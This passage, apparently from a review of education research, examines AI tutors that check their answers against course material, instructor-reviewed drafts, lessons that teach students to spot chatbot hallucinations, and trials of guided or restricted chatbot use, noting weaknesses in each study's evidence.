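A check against the prompt also cannot detect a mistake in the prompt. Qian and colleagues' pupils had to write 200 to 300 words, but the prompt given to the models specified 300 to 400. Advice that repeated the higher range would have matched the prompt and still misled the pupil. In a statistics course, a wrong formula in the teacher's notes would go undetected in the same way.

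### Checking each claim against course material

EduGuard is a tutor for introductory programming that checks both the content and the form of its answers. It first classifies the student's question and fetches passages from instructor-approved material. It then decides whether to explain, hint, help with debugging, correct a misconception or refuse. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the reply only after this decision.

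The software splits the reply into individual claims and looks for course passages that support each one. A different model estimates the probability that a claim follows from a passage, and a claim counts as supported at 65 per cent or above. If more than a fifth of the claims lack support, or a separate check finds that the reply gives away the answer, the software writes a second draft. If that draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance on how to continue.

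The one-fifth limit affects short and long replies differently. A single unsupported claim blocks a reply with four claims, because it makes up a quarter of the total, but a reply with ten claims can pass with two unsupported ones.

Hossain and colleagues compared EduGuard with other tutors on 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants wrote for this test. The four systems in this table used the same Llama model.

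| System | Correct answers | Unsupported claims | Answers given away where forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring prompt only | 82.5% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Course material only | 84.8% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| Course material, with the model checking its own answer | 88.1% | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Course material alone reduced unsupported claims but did not stop the model from giving answers away, partly because the material can contain the answers. When asked for the full code of a lab exercise, the version with only course material returned nearly complete code based on the lab instructions. This version also lacked the tutoring prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

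The researchers also removed parts of EduGuard one at a time. Without the check on claims, the share of unsupported claims doubled to 10 per cent, while giveaways rose only from 9.8 to 13.2 per cent. Without the step that chooses the type of help, giveaways rose to 27 per cent. A tutor evidently gives away fewer answers if it chooses a suitable type of help before it writes.

An unsupported claim may be true but missing from the course notes. The figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's formulas, supported and unsupported claims should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 94.3 for EduGuard and 72.3 for the version with only a tutoring prompt. The hallucination figures therefore seem to leave out some unsupported claims, and the ranking of the systems is more informative than the exact rates.

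About one EduGuard answer in ten was still incorrect. In a sample of 110 errors, the most common cause was that the system had not found a detailed enough passage (31 per cent). In another 24 per cent, the checker would have needed to trace or run the code. The checker can use lecture notes to confirm that a `while` loop stops when its condition becomes false, but not to determine whether the loop in a student's program ever stops. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a component that runs the code.

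Ten undergraduates also tried EduGuard. Each solved one task with EduGuard and a similar one with a tutor based on GPT-4o-mini, in varying order. Scores rose from 68.4 to 81.2 per cent with EduGuard and from 67.9 to 74.2 per cent with the other tutor. These gains were 0.41 and 0.20 of the possible improvement, respectively. The rate of over-reliance was 17 per cent with EduGuard and 38 per cent with the other tutor, whose code students more often copied unchanged. Because the trial had only ten students and tested them straight after each task, the results mainly show that a larger trial would be worthwhile. They also cannot show which part of EduGuard helped, because the two tutors differed in almost everything.

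### Drafts that a teacher reviews

A person can also check the software's answers. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2025) describes an assistant for the online forum of a second-year programming course at the University of Auckland. When a student posted a question, the instructor could ask GPT-4 to draft a reply, and could add extra instructions and passages from course material or earlier discussions. Students saw the text only after the instructor had approved it.

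In the first six weeks, the instructor used the assistant to answer 95 of 253 posts. More than half of those answers needed fewer than ten edits, and some needed none. Most edits were deletions. When one student wanted only to clarify a detail of an assignment, the draft included a code example, which the instructor removed. An automatic check for unsupported claims might not have flagged that example, since the code may have been correct.

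Qiao and colleagues do not count the drafts that the instructor rejected, so nobody can calculate an approval rate. In an interview, the instructor described often deleting a first draft and asking for another with more specific guidance. Occasionally the second attempt was no better, and the instructor wrote most of the answer by hand. The 95 published answers are therefore better evidence of the quality of the drafts that survived than of drafts in general.

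The researchers did not measure time either. The instructor felt that the assistant saved a lot of time when the answer was in the assignment handouts but hard to recall. Short answers were sometimes quicker to write without the assistant, and choosing background material for a draft could be slow. These are one instructor's impressions, from a course with 307 students. This kind of review also suits a forum because students there do not expect an immediate reply. A student working on an exercise late at night would have to wait until the instructor was available.

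### Missed errors and blocked help

Any check has to balance letting bad answers through against holding back good ones. Hossain and colleagues measured both mistakes by varying the share of unsupported claims that EduGuard tolerates.

| Unsupported claims tolerated | Unsupported claims that remained | Good replies needlessly refused or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
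| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% |

The strictest setting removed about one more unsupported claim in a hundred than the middle one, but it also held up nearly nine more good replies in a hundred. A needless rewrite causes little more than a short delay, but after a needless refusal the student may give up or take the question to a general chatbot with no checks.

The right balance depends on what the reply contains. A false formula can spoil a whole problem set, as in the statistics experiment, so a strict check on formulas is worth some refusals. A question such as "Whose scores does `grade_book[1]` contain?" contains almost no claim that could be false. Hint ladders may therefore make checking easier, because they start with questions, which leave less to verify. Questions still need checking because they can also mislead, as when a student is asked why their loop never stops and assumes that it doesn't,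 even though it does.

### Practice in checking

If students see only checked answers, they get no practice in finding errors themselves, and they may stop looking. Even if they stop completely, they will believe fewer errors in the short run as long as the check removes a larger share of errors than they would have caught on their own.

In the statistics experiment, learners reported about 15 per cent of the errors, so even a poor check would have left them better off. On the most generous reading of that experiment, half of the learners recovered from an error, so a check would have to remove more than half of the errors to do better. EduGuard's check removed about half of the unsupported claims. The Duke engineering students rejected 92 per cent of the wrong physics solutions when asked to judge them, and few automatic checks would match that. The objection is therefore weak for beginners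 and becomes stronger as they learn, which suggests relaxing the checks over time, as with any other scaffold.

Students may also trust a course chatbot more than they should. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in an upper-year introduction to databases a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment in spring 2024. The tutor often explained one difficult question badly. After students consulted it, their average mark on that question fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Several students commented that they trusted the tutor because the instructor had approved it. Some did not want to be responsible for checking it, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's and not their own.

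The Auckland students had even less reason to check, because they often could not tell that a model had drafted the answer. They knew the forum included an AI assistant, but about three quarters of the drafts the instructor requested were for anonymous posts, which looked as if another student had written them.

Software that checks its answers can still leave students something to verify. Some students in the databases course asked for references to the textbook or the lectures. EduGuard already looks for course passages that support each claim, so it could show these next to its answer and ask the student whether the passages support the claims. This would let beginners practise comparing a claim with a source, while the software still caught some of the errors they missed. Hossain and colleagues do not report trying this.

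## Lessons that teach students to spot hallucinations

Students who switch from a checked course chatbot to an ordinary one have to catch its errors themselves, and some teachers have designed lessons to prepare them. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded what students did, as well as what they knew, before and after such a lesson. The researchers, most of them at the University of Chicago, taught it in June 2025 in a three-week summer course on language models for high-school students. Of the 30 students, 19 agreed to join the study. Sixteen had already taken a computing course, and nearly all used chatbots at least sometimes.

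### The Chicago lesson

The 2.5-hour lesson mixed short lectures with exercises and covered three causes of false answers:

- A model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has no training data. Students prompted several models to work out their cutoffs.
- A model picks each word by probability, so it can produce a plausible title for an article that does not exist.
- Training on users' preferences can make a model sycophantic. Students also used a model to write disinformation.

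The rest of the lesson covered two remedies: using chatbots that search the web or retrieve documents, and checking answers against other sources. The teachers stressed that a chatbot with web search can still be wrong.

Students did two tasks before the lesson and repeated them with new questions afterwards. In one, they answered short questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The chatbots supplied for the task could not search the web, and their training data ended before she announced the tour. In the other, students took a side in a debate, such as whether influencers should meet the same ethical standards as journalists, and listed ten sources they could cite.

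The students worked on a web page that logged their typing, their prompts, what they pasted and each time they left the page. If a student pasted in ten links at once and submitted them straight away, the researchers concluded that the student had not checked them. The page could not record what students did on other websites, so the researchers used the students' short written accounts for that.

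### Better on facts than on citations

Before the course, all 19 students agreed that chatbots can give false information. Only one mentioned out-of-date training data as a reason, and that student later used the chatbot's answers about current events without checking them. Eleven of the other 18 checked the chatbot's answers or used a better source.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who described the knowledge cutoff | 1 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
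| Current-events questions put straight to the supplied chatbot | 42% | 16% |
| Students with every current-events answer right | 10 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Students who described errors caused by word-by-word generation | 3 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Students who listed a source that does not exist | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

Eight students' scores on current events rose and none fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the second round had two questions instead of four, which made a perfect score easier. On citations, four students stopped listing non-existent sources and one started, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the four students who still listed non-existent sources had used a reliable method for the current-events questions that day.

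The improvement on current events came mostly from students choosing a different tool. The researchers counted a student as guarding against hallucination if they used anything other than a chatbot without web access, so someone who went straight to a search engine qualified without judging a chatbot's answer. Students benefit from learning not to ask an offline model about this year's news, but this rule would not help a student who has received a false formula for the standard error. The rule also matters less now that many chatbots search the web.

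The gains in knowledge may not be due to the lesson alone. The first knowledge test came before the course, and the first week covered how developers train models and how models choose words. The lesson apparently took place in the second week.

The pre-lesson results also suggest that checking was not a general habit. Eleven students took precautions on current events and ten checked all their sources, but only four did both, compared with about six if the two behaviours were unrelated.

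### Effort, feedback and reminders

Li and colleagues use the Fogg Behavior Model, a theory from research on persuasive technology, to explain the difference between the tasks. According to the model, people act when they are motivated, find the action easy enough and are prompted by a trigger, such as a reminder. Harder actions take more motivation. The researchers point to similar gaps between knowledge and behaviour in online privacy, where people who say they value it often skip basic precautions, and in exercise, where half of those who start a programme drop out within six months.

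The theory fits the two tasks fairly well. Typing a question into a search engine takes no more effort than typing it into a chatbot, but finding ten sources by searching takes far more effort than asking a chatbot for a list. Opening every link on the list is also tedious. In the first round, students had ten minutes for the task, or one minute per source. Several said they used a chatbot because it was more efficient, but one experienced debater found it easier to search for sources and did so both times.

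But the tasks also differed in feedback. The teachers went over the answers to the first current-events questions, so students found out when the chatbot had misled them. Four said this was why they had switched to a search engine, and one wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me." In contrast, nobody told students straight away which of their sources did not exist. The study cannot show whether effort or feedback mattered more, but a teacher could easily test this by giving one class an immediate report on its broken links.

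The chatbot's wording may have prompted students to check its answers. They checked 3 of the 16 answers given without any reservation, compared with 6 of the 10 that mentioned the chatbot's cutoff or advised them to look elsewhere. The numbers are tiny, and some students contributed several answers. Still, unlike a notice at the bottom of the screen, such wording can warn students selectively. It worked here because the model could detect that a question was about recent events.

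Extra motivation may have only a limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong. Paying them for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without the model reached 27 per cent.

The Chicago study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from different questions. The students had chosen an academic summer programme and were probably more motivated than most. They also repeated the tasks immediately after a lesson on hallucination, which was a strong reminder to be careful. The results therefore do not show what the students would do with ordinary homework a month later.

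### When looking for the error is the assignment

Students can miss an error even when they know they should look for one and will be marked on it. Second-year economics and management students at King's College London had to evaluate a ChatGPT-3.5 answer to an econometrics question as part of their coursework. The exercise was worth 15 per cent of the marks, according to *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, an Innovation News Network article by the two lecturers who studied the exercise. The instructions were to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. Dang and Nguyen report in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* that only 20 per cent of the 211 students identified the hallucination.

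The Duke engineering students did far better with wrong physics solutions, but they only had to reject one option on a multiple-choice question, whereas the econometrics students had to find the fault in a written answer. Econometrics students with stronger academic records, better writing and more scepticism towards AI were more likely to find it, while skill at applying memorised knowledge helped less. By the final exam, students who had missed the error did as well as those who had found it. Dang and Nguyen credit the feedback after the coursework, but their study had no comparison group without feedback.

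Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* also included a randomised experiment, which tested the effect of a piece of information rather than a lesson. A survey two months later asked students about their attitudes to AI. Half of them, chosen at random, first read that only a minority of their classmates had found the error. Only 43 students responded. On a four-point scale, those who had read the statement averaged about 1.7 for confidence in detecting AI errors, compared with 3.4 for the others, and 3.7 for worry about hallucinations, compared with 2.3. Both groups averaged about 3.3 for wanting more training.

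These figures are right only if the column headings in the paper's table are the wrong way round. As printed, the table shows that the informed students were more confident, which contradicts both the paper's text and the lecturers' article. The group sizes also differ between the text and the table, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is right.

Lower confidence is a reasonable response to learning that four in five classmates missed an error. But the survey did not include another faulty answer for students to examine, so it does not show whether the less confident students had become better at finding errors.

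### A programming partner that makes mistakes on purpose

AlgoGPT, a tutor for data structures and algorithms, has students practise finding errors during ordinary exercises. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (Balakrishnan, Kway and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use with 907 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In its Navigator Mode, the student explains in plain language what the program should do, and an AI agent writes the code, which the student cannot edit. The agent is instructed to introduce subtle mistakes of the kind a student might make. The student must accept or reject the code, and the agent then asks for further instructions.

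Suppose a student asks an agent for a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding half of the list. The agent writes a loop that runs while `low < high`, where `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still to be searched. The condition should be `low <= high`. With the list 2, 5, 9, the program finds 5 but reports that 2 and 9 are missing, because it stops before checking the last remaining item. A student who tests only 5 will accept the code, but one who also tests 2 and 9 will see the error and can tell the agent to check the last item too.

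The students worked on 27 problems over four lab sessions. The researchers assigned each problem to Navigator Mode, Driver Mode or an ordinary chat. In Driver Mode, students wrote the code and the tutor gave only questions and hints. The chat also withheld solutions. Pass rates in the four labs ranged from 76.5 to 91.5 per cent with the chat and from 39 to 78 per cent in Navigator Mode. They were usually lowest in Driver Mode. The problems were not matched for difficulty, so the modes may not explain the differences.

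Pass rates also do not measure how many of the agent's mistakes students caught. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how often students rejected faulty code, and they did not test students before and after. About 74 per cent of sessions lasted until time ran out. The researchers interpret this as persistence but acknowledge that repeated attempts could also reflect confusion. Across the three modes, 62 per cent of students succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. In a survey of 155 students, ratings were somewhat above neutral for reflecting on their work and only just above neutral for motivation to continue.

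### Whether to tell students, and the risk of teaching the error

A teacher who plants errors, as the researchers in the statistics experiment did, must decide how much to tell students. If students know that every reply contains a mistake, they can practise finding it without being misled, but they don't practise deciding when to look. If the errors are secret, the teacher can see whether students check unprompted, but students who miss the errors may learn something false, and those who find out later may stop trusting the course's materials. A compromise is to tell students that some replies in a session will contain errors, without saying which, and go through every error before the session ends.

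This requires a complete list of the errors, which AlgoGPT cannot guarantee. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell an intended flaw from a misunderstanding by the model, and students have the same difficulty. If the agent sorts a list in the wrong direction, the error may be intended, or the student may have forgotten to specify the direction. Teachers could avoid this problem by writing the faulty programs themselves, but the agent could then no longer respond to each student's plan.

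Mistakes that students might make are useful for practice because they expose real misunderstandings. They are also the most likely to reinforce those misunderstandings, since a student who believes that the loop should stop at one item will see nothing wrong with `low < high`. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognise this risk, especially for students who fail repeatedly, and suggest adjusting the severity of the flaws to the student. The teacher's correction matters most when errors are planted in written explanations, because students cannot run an explanation to test it.

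### From a garbled map to a faulty derivation

Some US schools now use much cruder errors to teach chatbots' flaws. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), describes a summer training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, asked an AI tool to make a world map. The audience gasped and laughed when the map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to teachers who don't want pupils to trust these tools too much.

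Charleston's course for pupils tells them to verify factual information and uses more realistic examples, such as a chatbot that makes up studies for a research paper. Utah's AI education specialist has led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The training begins with how AI works and covers hallucinations, bias and privacy.

The map is memorable and could surprise someone who thinks AI is infallible, but the audience spotted its errors immediately because they already knew how to spell Mali. A faulty derivation is much harder to spot. Suppose a chatbot has to find the standard deviation of the difference between two independent measurements with standard deviations of 5 and 4. It correctly squares them to get variances of 25 and 16, but then subtracts one from the other and takes the square root of 9, which gives a neat but wrong answer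 of 3. The variances of independent measurements add even when the measurements are subtracted, so the correct answer is √41, or about 6.4.

Pupils who have laughed at "Sopth" may conclude that AI errors look ridiculous and that a neat derivation is therefore safe. No study cited here tests the map, but an Estonian experiment comes fairly close. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year high-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text on how it works and fails, with screenshots of real errors. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were plausible but wrong.

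| Response to ChatGPT's suggestions | Brief introduction | Text with examples of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in accepted errors was not statistically significant, but the rise in rejected correct suggestions was. Students who had read about errors became more cautious but no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. They accepted correct suggestions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the brief introduction, but only about 14 points more often with the longer text. The experiment was too small to show whether the longer text reduces accepted errors, since the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Students also spent only about four minutes on the longer text. However, TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting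 incorrect advice from AI* reports a similar result from a German research group, in which urging people to distrust AI advice on classifying images tended to worsen their performance.

A demonstration would probably prepare students better if it used an error from their own subject and showed how to expose it. For the derivation, a teacher could ask what happens when both measurements have the same standard deviation. The chatbot's method gives zero, which would mean that two independent measurements always differ by the same amount. Students who know enough statistics to interpret this result can see that it is absurd without knowing the correct rule. They can also test other formulas with simple cases.

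### Checking without a reminder

Knowing that models make errors, knowing how to check an answer and checking it without being told to are separate things. All the Chicago students knew beforehand that chatbots can be wrong. The econometrics students had clear instructions to check, but most could not find the error. In the citation task, any student could have opened the links, yet some submitted sources that did not exist. A lesson can therefore succeed at one of these things and fail at another, and a quiz about hallucination measures only whether students know that models make errors.

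A French study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence that a lesson can change behaviour beyond the lesson itself. It compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Most were 13 to 15 years old. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot for six science problems on topics the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information, and nobody told the pupils this.

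Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not predict their behaviour or scores, so judging a course by such questionnaires could be misleading.

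The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the later test, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the workshop. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources. The study shows that pupils can keep questioning prompts and replies for two days, but the habit of checking a textbook may be harder to build because it takes more effort.

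Teachers could measure unprompted checking without planting any errors. Weeks after a lesson, they could set an ordinary assignment that asks for sources, say nothing about hallucination, and count how many of the submitted sources exist. Comparing classes that had the lesson with classes that haven't had it yet would show whether students keep checking without a reminder.

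## Guided and restricted use in real courses

Because lessons on hallucination last a few hours and students use chatbots all term, some courses also shape everyday use. They limit how much help students can get, change how the chatbot responds or give students rules for using it. One reason to limit help comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students, described in *AI Literacy Over Tool Design* (Azimi, 2026). Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved the students' practice scores but lowered their marks on a later exam without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints without answers did not lower exam marks.

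Three trials published in 2026 tested such support in university courses. Azimi gave students a chatbot with a limited number of hints. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared a tutor that asked questions with one that made students improve their prompts. Amanlou and colleagues taught students six rules for using an ordinary chatbot. All three trials measured learning and habits, but not whether students could detect wrong answers.

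| Trial | Course and students | Comparison | Closest measure to detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimi | Data analysis, 33 master's students, seven weeks | Limited AI coach, or any AI tools | Students' ratings of how critically they evaluated AI output |
| Brender and colleagues | Mobile robotics, 66 graduate students in labs, then 52 in a project | Questioning tutor, or prompt-refining tutor | None |
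| Amanlou and colleagues | Probability and statistics, 37 undergraduates in the final analysis, four weeks | Chatbot with rules, chatbot without rules, or no chatbot | Signs of verification in chat transcripts |

### Twenty-five hints per session

Azimi randomly assigned 16 students at Delft University of Technology to use the AI Study Coach and 17 to use any AI tools they liked. Both groups did weekly programming exercises in notebooks that combine code, results and text. The Coach explained results and design choices but did not write code. When a student was stuck, it gave increasingly specific hints, much like the hint ladder described earlier. Students could ask for up to 25 hints and use AI for up to 15 minutes per session. They also had to tag any code that came from AI and write a short reflection at the end.

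The two groups improved by similar amounts on a ten-question concept test and received equivalent marks on their assignments. The Coach group reported more confidence in their competence. Since their results were no better, some of that confidence may have been misplaced.

The hint budget did not make students ration their requests sensibly. Some spent most of it on the first problems and had little left for the harder ones at the end. Others saved their hints and finished with most unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted tools, which would have made the two groups' experiences more alike. Some students also said that when they used other chatbots at home, they asked themselves whether a question was worth a hint.

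The trial was too small to show that the Coach made no difference to learning. With groups of 16 and 17, even identical average scores would be compatible with a true advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations for either group. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average effect of individual tutoring at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Azimi therefore reports no significance tests. Azimi also does not specify whether students completed the assignments and the concept test without AI, so the scores may partly reflect help from whatever tool each student had.

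Several students in both groups made their own rules for using AI. Some wrote a solution first and used AI only to check it. Others let AI handle the syntax but wrote the logic themselves, or withheld part of a problem so that they had to reason about it. These students did better in both groups, and the highest marks went to those who best understood how language models work, all of whom were self-taught in the subject. Azimi concludes that how well students govern their own use of AI matters more than the tool's design. The trial cannot establish this, because stronger students may be more likely to make rules and to read about language models. Another trial could test it by randomly assigning some students to write their own rules.

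Students who write a solution first do their own reasoning, but if they then ask a chatbot to check it, they still rely on the chatbot to find the mistakes. The Coach trial did not measure how often the chatbot found them.

### A questioning tutor and a prompt-refining tutor

Brender and colleagues compared two tutors at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Both used GPT-5 and retrieved passages from the course materials. If a student typed "fix my robot's path", the prompt-refining tutor would explain that the request was too vague and suggest two better versions. One might name the faulty function and ask why the robot turns too early. The tutor would answer only once the prompt was clear and showed an intention to learn. The questioning tutor would ask what the student expected the robot to do, and would keep asking questions instead of giving the solution.

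Students used their randomly assigned tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks. Each session consisted of a test, 75 minutes of programming and another test. In the first session, students with the questioning tutor did about 0.8 standard deviations worse on the programming tasks. This gap disappeared by the second session. Learning did not differ significantly between the groups in either of the first two sessions.

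In the third session, the questioning group's learning gain was 0.72 standard deviations larger than the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 1.30). But the questioning group had started 0.52 below the other, so it finished only about 0.20 ahead. Some of its gain could be because a group that scores low on one test partly by bad luck tends to do better on the next. The first test also asked students to explain an algorithm in their own words, while the second was mostly multiple choice. One favourable session out of three is therefore weak evidence that the questioning tutor taught more.

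For a three-week project afterwards, students could use a version of the chatbot without either kind of support. Brender and colleagues grouped the 52 students who used it by their prompts. Of the 29 who had worked with the questioning tutor, 13 mainly asked for explanations of code or concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. Eight of those 23 mainly sent poorly specified requests to fix errors, compared with 2 of the 29. The two groups' prompts had not differed significantly in this way during the third lab.

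Project teams with more students who asked the chatbot for explanations also scored higher on an oral exam than teams with more students who asked it to fix errors. But the project users were volunteers, and students who wanted to understand the material might have asked for explanations and done well in the exam anyway. The link with the earlier tutor is more persuasive because students were randomly assigned to the tutor they used, although they then chose whether to use the chatbot in the project.

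Students who ask for explanations may learn more, but they also receive more text that, unlike code, they cannot check by running it. Brender and colleagues did not record whether the explanations were correct or whether students noticed any errors.

The students preferred the prompt-refining tutor and thought it helped them learn more. It was also easier to use passively. In the third lab, students copied 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

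### Six rules for using an ordinary chatbot

Teachers can also leave the chatbot unchanged and teach students how to use it. Amanlou and colleagues did this in a voluntary summer course at the University of Tehran. After the first week, they divided 50 engineering students into three groups with similar scores. One group practised without a chatbot, one used GPT-4o-mini freely, and one used it after training and with weekly reminders. All students took the quizzes and final exam without help.

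Three people read 67 chat transcripts and judged whether each one satisfied six rules.

| Rule | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasoning before answers | 22% | 100% |
| Ask for explanations of concepts | 96% | 100% |
| Ask for hints one step at a time | 7% | 41% |
| Practise actively, for example by recalling material | 11% | 26% |
| Verify answers and judge how far to trust them | 30% | 41% |
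| Use the chatbot ethically, without help on tests | 59% | 70% |

The contrast in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Amanlou and colleagues moved two students from the free group to the guided group because those students had used the chatbot as the rules recommended, and moved two guided students the other way. The percentages in the table evidently describe the regrouped students. Those for guided use add up to 3.78 rules per transcript, close to the regrouped average of 3.73 but well above the original 3.21. Regrouping raised the guided group's average partly by removing some of the students who did not follow the rules. By original assignment, students averaged 3.21 rules with guidance and 2.43 without, which is still a significant difference.

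Guidance had little visible effect on verification, since the difference between 30 and 41 per cent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.569). The transcripts also leave out any checking done outside the chat, such as in a textbook. A student can count as verifying after questioning a correct answer, or as not verifying in a conversation that contains no errors. The measure therefore describes a habit and cannot show how many wrong answers students caught.

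The results illustrate why practice scores can mislead. On the fourth practice set, students with free use of the chatbot averaged 66 out of 100, and those with guided use averaged 52. On the following quiz, taken without the chatbot, the free group averaged 57 and the guided group 73. The guided group also scored 14 points higher than the free group on the final exam, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference ran from −1 to 29.

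Regrouping the students makes even the quiz result hard to interpret. In an extreme case, if two students who score 90 swapped places with two who score 40, in groups of 12, each group's average would move by about 8 points in opposite directions. The swap alone would create a gap of nearly 17 points, while the actual gap between the guided and free groups was 16. Amanlou and colleagues settled the new groups before looking at the scores, but students who use a chatbot thoughtfully without training may well be stronger students. The researchers describe the results as associations and call for larger randomised trials.

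### Earlier guidance with GPT-3

Researchers were already testing such guidance in early 2023. In *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds: a list of suggestions, examples of good conversations, a reflective exercise on what to ask, and an instruction to solve the problem before using the chatbot. In a third-year databases course, 145 students received random combinations of these before using a GPT-3 tutor for an assignment.

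Students without guidance more often pasted the assignment question straight into the chat, although the reflective exercise did not reduce this. Students told to solve the problem first averaged 57 per cent on the assignment, compared with 61 per cent for the others. On a final exam two weeks later, taken without the tutor, they averaged 56 and 55 per cent respectively. Kumar and colleagues treat these classroom figures as exploratory.

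They then gave 356 online participants one of the four kinds of guidance, or none, along with GPT-3 and four maths problems. The guidance made no significant difference to scores. Participants' trust in the model's answers, rated on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.4 after the guidance to 3.5 after the problems. Some may have noticed wrong answers, but the study didn't measure whether they detected particular errors, so the fall could also reflect answers that were merely unhelpful.

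### Hints that students do not take up

Hints and guiding questions help only if students respond to them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how often students do so in nine collections of tutoring conversations. The paper reports a total of 9,490 chats, although the figures for the separate collections add up to 9,098.

They used two measures, chatbot scaffolding and student uptake. A chatbot's reply scores highly on scaffolding if it does not reveal the answer, addresses the student's particular mistake, asks a guiding question, gives only a small hint and keeps to the task. Uptake measures whether the student goes along with this guidance. If the chatbot asks which pupil's scores a list contains, answering the question counts as uptake, but replying "just give me the line of code" does not.

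GPT-5-mini rated both on a scale from 1 to 5 at every turn, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each chat. They then converted uptake to a scale from −1 to 1:

uptake = (average rating − 3) ÷ 2

A score of 1 means that the student followed the tutor throughout, and −1 means that the student set the direction throughout.

| Kind of conversation | Average scaffolding, 1 to 5 | Average uptake, −1 to 1 |
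|---|---|---|
| Four collections used to develop or test tutoring models | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three chatbots designed to scaffold, used by real students | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two chatbots without scaffolding, used by real students | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Developers who test a tutor on the first kind of conversation will therefore expect more cooperation than they are likely to get. In two of those four collections, a language model played the student. But real pupils also followed human tutors closely, with an average uptake of 0.76 in the collection that recorded such lessons. Ignoring a person's question is more awkward than ignoring a chatbot's. In the second row, the 0.68 comes from conversations selected as good examples. The other two averages were 0.30 and 0.36.

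Chats with more scaffolding also showed somewhat more uptake by real students. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the chatbots designed to scaffold and 0.31 for the others. These correlations are modest, though Neagu and colleagues consider them negligible. They leave most of the variation between chats unexplained, so making a tutor ask more questions will not by itself make students answer them.

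The uptake scores are also approximate. Two people who reviewed 282 chats agreed with about 79 per cent of the scores. Where a chatbot offered no hints, a low score mainly shows that the student chose what to talk about.

### Answer-seeking in 500 conversations

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) studied 500 conversations from four courses. Four hundred came from biochemistry, medical science and data science courses, where optional tools guided students through questions, practice or reflection. The other hundred came from a computing course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework. Those hundred belong to one of the collections that Neagu and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not fully independent.

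GPT-5 classified 66.5 per cent of the conversations with the guided tools as answer-seeking, compared with 92 per cent of those with the unrestricted assistant. It classified 15.5 per cent of the guided conversations and 2 per cent of the unrestricted ones as exploratory, meaning that students mostly asked about processes, connections between ideas or hypothetical cases. The guided tools may have encouraged more exploration, but the courses and subjects also differed.

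Kobler and colleagues report that when the chatbot offered guidance, students ignored it 49 per cent of the time, reworded their question to avoid it 21 per cent of the time and directly asked for the answer 18 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's resistance score, which counts a demand for the answer as 1 and a bypassed hint as 0.5. If the percentages covered all the guidance, the score would be about 0.53, but the reported averages are around 0.23. Students avoided some of the guidance, but probably less than the percentages suggest.

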